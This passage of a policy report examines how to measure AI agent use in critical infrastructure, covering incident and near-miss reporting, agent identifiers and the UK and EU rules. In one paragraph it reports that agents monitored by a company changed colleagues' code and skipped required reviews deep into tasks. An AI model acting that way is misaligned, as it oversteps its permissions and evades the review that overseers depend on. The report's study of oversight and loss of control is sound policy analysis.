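*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *I*ₜ − *R*ₜ,

where *S* is the stock, *I* is installations and *R* is retirements. Growth of 9% means that the stock rose by about 410,000 in 2025, so roughly 200,000 robots must have left service. Nobody visits factories to count these. The federation has traditionally assumed that a robot works for 12 years.

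That assumption is acceptable for machines that last for years, but an agent may last anywhere from seconds to years. Microsoft's figure of more than 50 million registered agents is like a total for installations. Nobody can calculate from it how many agents are still in use without knowing how many have since been abandoned by customers.

The International Federation of Robotics also publishes robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 employees. The world average in manufacturing is 152, and South Korea has the highest figure, 1,066. A similar ratio for agents would depend heavily on what counts as one agent. If the 600 account holders at the invented electricity utility were its whole staff, it would have 200 configured agents, or about 1,670 running instances, per 10,000 employees.

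Driverless cars have a natural unit of activity, the mile, and American regulators require companies to report crashes, so analysts can calculate crashes per mile. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

That comparison also needed data on how often people crash, which public authorities and insurers had collected for decades. Operators may have no similar data for the jobs they give to agents. If a water company doesn't record how many alarms its night staff miss before it replaces them with an agent, it can't tell whether the agent does better.

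AI capabilities are easier to measure than AI use, because a tester needs only the model. METR, an independent evaluator, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in skilled people's working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the UK AI Security Institute first found that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February the doubling time had fallen to under five months.

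These tests can be run without asking operators to fill in a form, but they don't show how any operator uses a model. Tabassi and colleagues warn that even strong laboratory results don't guarantee dependable behaviour in practice.

Software vulnerabilities have no physical form, yet security teams count them routinely. The public CVE catalogue gives each listed flaw a number that stays the same whichever company's product contains it. For example, a flaw in a widely used logging component that caused alarm in December 2021 is CVE-2021-44228. Because suppliers and customers use the same number, they can track how long each flaw stays open. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October that a central monitoring service had helped cut the time government takes to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New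 AI Security Plans*.

The number of known flaws is a worse indicator than the time taken to fix them, because the number rises when people search harder. Participants in a series of government hackathons used frontier AI to find over 400 flaws in public sector software. The software was no less secure afterwards, but a count of known flaws would have risen.

Algorithmic trading poses the measurement problem most similar to that of agents, because software and people act in the same market and an order may last less than a second. The EU's *Directive 2014/65/EU*, known as MiFID II, requires trading firms to flag orders that an algorithm generated, so that an exchange can identify the algorithm and the person responsible. An investigator can then separate one algorithm's orders from those of the firm's human traders. A water company whose agent works through an engineer's login can't separate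 the agent's actions from the engineer's.

None of these five sets of records measures reliance. The robot count doesn't show whether a factory could keep working without its robots, and Waymo's mileage doesn't show how its passengers would travel if the service stopped. The indicators for agents therefore lag behind in measuring deployment and activity, but not reliance, which is hard to measure for almost any technology.

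### Which explanations hold up

Agents leave no physical trace, but neither do software vulnerabilities or trading algorithms, and the data on those are better, so this can't be the main reason for poor data on agents. Short lifetimes can't be the main reason either, because they only make copies of an agent harder to count. Even if a copy runs for ten seconds, its actions can be recorded as well as a trader's orders, provided that the software logs which agent took them.

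The lack of an agreed unit is an obstacle that a convention can remove. The three-axis threshold for counting a machine as a robot is somewhat arbitrary, but it works because everyone uses it. Tabassi and colleagues argue against fixing a single definition of an agent, because the technology changes faster than the term's meaning and rules could end up tied to outdated ideas. They prefer to describe systems by features such as autonomy and capacity to learn. Statisticians could record these features for each system and still publish totals for a stated cut-off. If they later moved the cut-off, they could recalculate earlier years from the same records.

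Private deployment is a bigger obstacle to counting agents than to counting robots. Robots also work inside private factories, but their manufacturers have records of selling them. If an operator builds an agent from a model that anyone can download, no supplier has a record of that agent.

Agents inside purchased software are a serious problem for measurement, and the history of software vulnerabilities suggests that identifiers alone won't solve it. In 2021 companies could use the shared number to identify the flaw, but not to find which of their products contained it. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, describes large organisations as running thousands of models, agents and outside services with limited visibility into the supply chain. Suppliers would also have to list the agents in their products,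 as some now list software components.

Indicators for agents lag largely because nobody is required to report agent use, although some good statistics on other technologies rely on voluntary reporting. The International Federation of Robotics, for example, uses annual surveys and was still inviting companies to take part in March 2026. Robot makers gain from knowing the size of their market, but an infrastructure operator has much less to gain from telling outsiders that it couldn't run its treatment works without an agent.

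The AI Agent Index shows that voluntary disclosure leaves out much of the information on safety. Staufer and colleagues found no information for 17% of all entries (227 of 1,350), but the share was 56% for entries on safety. Developers publish plenty about what their agents can do, because this helps to sell them.

Secrecy around infrastructure limits what can be published more than what can be collected, because a regulator can gather data in confidence. But it does deprive outside researchers of some alternative sources. For example, HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) reports that the body overseeing British corporate reporting has confirmed that companies needn't disclose commercially sensitive information or details of technical controls when they report on cyber security. Annual reports are therefore unlikely to reveal which agents can change pump settings.

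Rapid change is a problem for any survey with long gaps between rounds. METR estimates that time horizons, the length of tasks that models can complete, are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, they would become about 100 times longer between rounds of a survey held every two years, like the recent British surveys of financial firms. Questions written for the first round could miss most of what agents do by the second. A catalogue such as CVE is easier to keep current because people add entries as they find flaws.

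### What time will fix

Some of these problems should shrink without new rules. More managers will learn what an agent is, statistical offices will improve their questions, and surveys that first asked about agents in 2026 will have a second result to compare. The technology may also become stable enough for the same questions to remain useful for several years, although METR's results show no sign of this yet.

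Suppliers won't declare embedded agents, agents won't get their own logins and operators won't report weak fallbacks just because time passes. Gondauri and Batiashvili were able to use published figures for the world's stock of robots, but they report that harmonised data on delegated AI tasks, audit logs and human override are not yet available globally. Such data will accumulate only if operators record them in a common format, which requires a standard and probably a legal duty. A common format is also easier to introduce before each supplier has built its own.

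### Whether agents need indicators of their own

Regulators could rely on reports that apply to every technology, because a household without water is equally badly off whether an agent, a pump or an engineer failed. Britain's rules for essential services already cover power cuts, equipment failure and human error as well as cyberattacks, and twelve regulators enforce them, according to the UK government's *Summary of the Bill*.

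Financial regulators can also oversee important suppliers directly. The Treasury recently designated five more "critical third parties". The Bank of England and two other regulators will jointly oversee the systemic services these suppliers provide to the financial sector (Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*). These rules don't go out of date when a supplier renames its product, and they don't require operators to fill in another form.

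Reports of this kind work well for counting harm, but they are much less likely to identify an agent as the cause. An operator can name the agent only if the operator's logs record what it did. If the agent used an engineer's login, the operator would probably attribute the harm to human error. Miller, in *Cyber security*, an opinion piece for the broadcaster LBC, writes that when his company, HelmGuard, began to monitor its own agents, it found that they had changed colleagues' code and skipped required reviews. These actions came 50 to 100 steps into a task, and he thinks nobody would have noticed them without the monitoring.

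Separate reports can also hide a shared cause. Suppose a faulty model update delays repairs at a water company, cancels appointments at a hospital and holds up wages at a payment processor on the same afternoon. Three regulators would each receive a report of a software fault, with no reason to connect it to the others. The Mills Review, a 2026 review for the FCA, recommended a coordinated response to AI events that affect several firms through shared dependencies, according to Deloitte's *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services*. Regulators could coordinate much sooner if each report named the model.

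Outage reports also come too late to measure reliance. If a water company replaces its night desk with an agent, outage reports won't show that it depends on the agent until the agent fails.

The best option is to keep the general reports and add a few fields for whether an agent was involved, which model and version it used, and which login it acted under. Operators should be able to answer "unknown", since the regulator could tell from a high share of unknowns that their logs are inadequate. Reports can evidently carry a label for AI, since Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro. But that figure measures attackers' use of AI, not how far operators rely on agents.

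### Reporting duties and their status

Several existing or planned duties could supply part of the missing data. The table shows their status in early December 2026.

| Duty | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | AI safety components in critical infrastructure | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | In force for model providers |
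| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Serious attacks on essential services; incidents caused by loss of control of an agent | Before Parliament |
| FCA incident rules | Significant AI failures and near misses at financial firms | Extension confirmed in October 2026 |
| US incident practices | Incidents while companies train and evaluate advanced AI | Voluntary |

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules, the most relevant to infrastructure, cover AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July that an amendment had postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The December 2027 date applies to these infrastructure uses.

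Even then, the rules will leave gaps. Suppliers will have to report serious incidents, which the Act defines to include a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. An overnight water outage might not qualify unless it also harmed someone's health. An agent that schedules repair crews may not count as a safety component, even if the town depends on it.

A new standard could improve suppliers' records before the rules apply. EN 18286:2026, the first harmonised standard under the Act, describes a quality management system that includes monitoring a product after its sale, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Suppliers don't have to use the standard, but those that do are presumed to meet the Act's requirements for quality management.

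Article 55 already requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A provider may notice a fault affecting many customers before any of them does, but it may not know that one of those customers is a water company.

Britain's bill has changed quickly. On 12 October the government said it would look at how to identify and report near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that the announcement had no timetable and that reporting might apply only to operators of essential services, not AI companies (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). A week later the government tabled an amendment to help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents occur, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). The House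 of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November (Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026).

Miller writes that the new clause lets the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent causes an incident. He doubts that it goes far enough, because an organisation that never had oversight of an agent can't lose it. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

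A parliamentary committee wants a separate AI safety law and lists the absence of mandatory incident and near-miss reporting among ten critical weaknesses, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. On 6 December, the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, responded to calls for new legislation by saying that Britain could lose access to the leading models if it imposed legal requirements on AI developers (Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). That argument has some force against rules on foreign developers, but very little against a rule requiring British water companies to report which agents they run.

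The American practices cover incidents during training and evaluation rather than in customers' operations, so they would reveal little about utilities even if every AI company followed them.

Where reports go could also affect whether anyone can combine them. In October, EU governments agreed on a negotiating position that would replace a proposed EU-wide portal for cyber and data incidents with one entry point in each member state, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin. The European Parliament had yet to adopt its own position. If the 27 entry points used different categories, their totals could not be combined, so it matters more that reports share the same fields than that they go through a single portal.

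Nearly all these duties concern incidents, so they wouldn't supply the number of agents or actions needed to calculate a failure rate. New York's order is unusual because utilities must report on use even when nothing has gone wrong.

### What near-miss reports can add

According to The Legal 500, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, called near-miss reporting for agents both a regulatory and a national security priority when she confirmed the extension of the FCA's incident rules on 19 October. The FCA will rely on its existing powers over AI rather than seek new ones.

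Near misses are useful because serious failures are too rare to show a trend. Suppose agents in a sector take 60 dangerous actions a year, and each has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards and causing an outage. The chance of a year with no outages is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. If dangerous actions double to 120, that chance is still about 30%. A regulator who counted only outages could easily miss the doubling, whereas near-miss reports would rise from about 59 to about 119 if operators noticed and reported every case.

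Operators will miss some cases and keep quiet about others. The American aviation system reduces the second problem by having pilots send confidential reports to NASA instead of the regulator that could penalise them. An energy or water regulator could similarly have an independent body collect the reports and pass on totals.

The rules also have to define what counts as one near miss. If an agent attempts 1,000 payments in a minute and the bank's controls block them all, the bank could report one event or 1,000. Counting attempts with a single cause as one event, and recording the number of attempts separately, would avoid most of the confusion. The rules also need to define the threshold for reporting. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommended that governments consider mandatory reporting, but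 found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

### Agent identifiers and registries

A shared identifier could let different organisations refer to the same agent, as CVE numbers let them refer to the same software flaw. According to The Legal 500, the FCA plans to work with industry, other regulators and AI companies on a framework for agents in finance that covers their identity and the authority people delegate to them. There appears to be no equivalent scheme for electricity or water.

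A useful identifier would have separate parts for the operator, the configured agent and the model version. For example, a water company's alarm agent could have the identifier W014-A07-M3, which its software would attach to every repair order. If the company switched to a new model, only the last part would change, so a regulator could still follow the agent from year to year. Any helpers that the agent started would use its identifier. The regulator could then use companies' logs to count the agents active in a given month, and search incident reports from several sectors for problems with model M3.

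An identifier scheme would miss any agent without an identifier, such as one an employee had installed privately. The login system would also have to verify each identifier, since otherwise an attacker's software could use one belonging to a trusted agent.

Under the AI Act, suppliers will have to register high-risk systems, and those for critical infrastructure will go into national registers instead of the EU database. These registers will list products, so like the list of approved medical devices, they won't show how widely operators use each one. A register of deployments would show this, but it could fill up with agents no longer in use.

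Labelling each action, as the trading rules do, avoids that problem because an agent that stops working also stops appearing in the log. A utility that already records who changed a pump setting and when would need to add only one field for the label.
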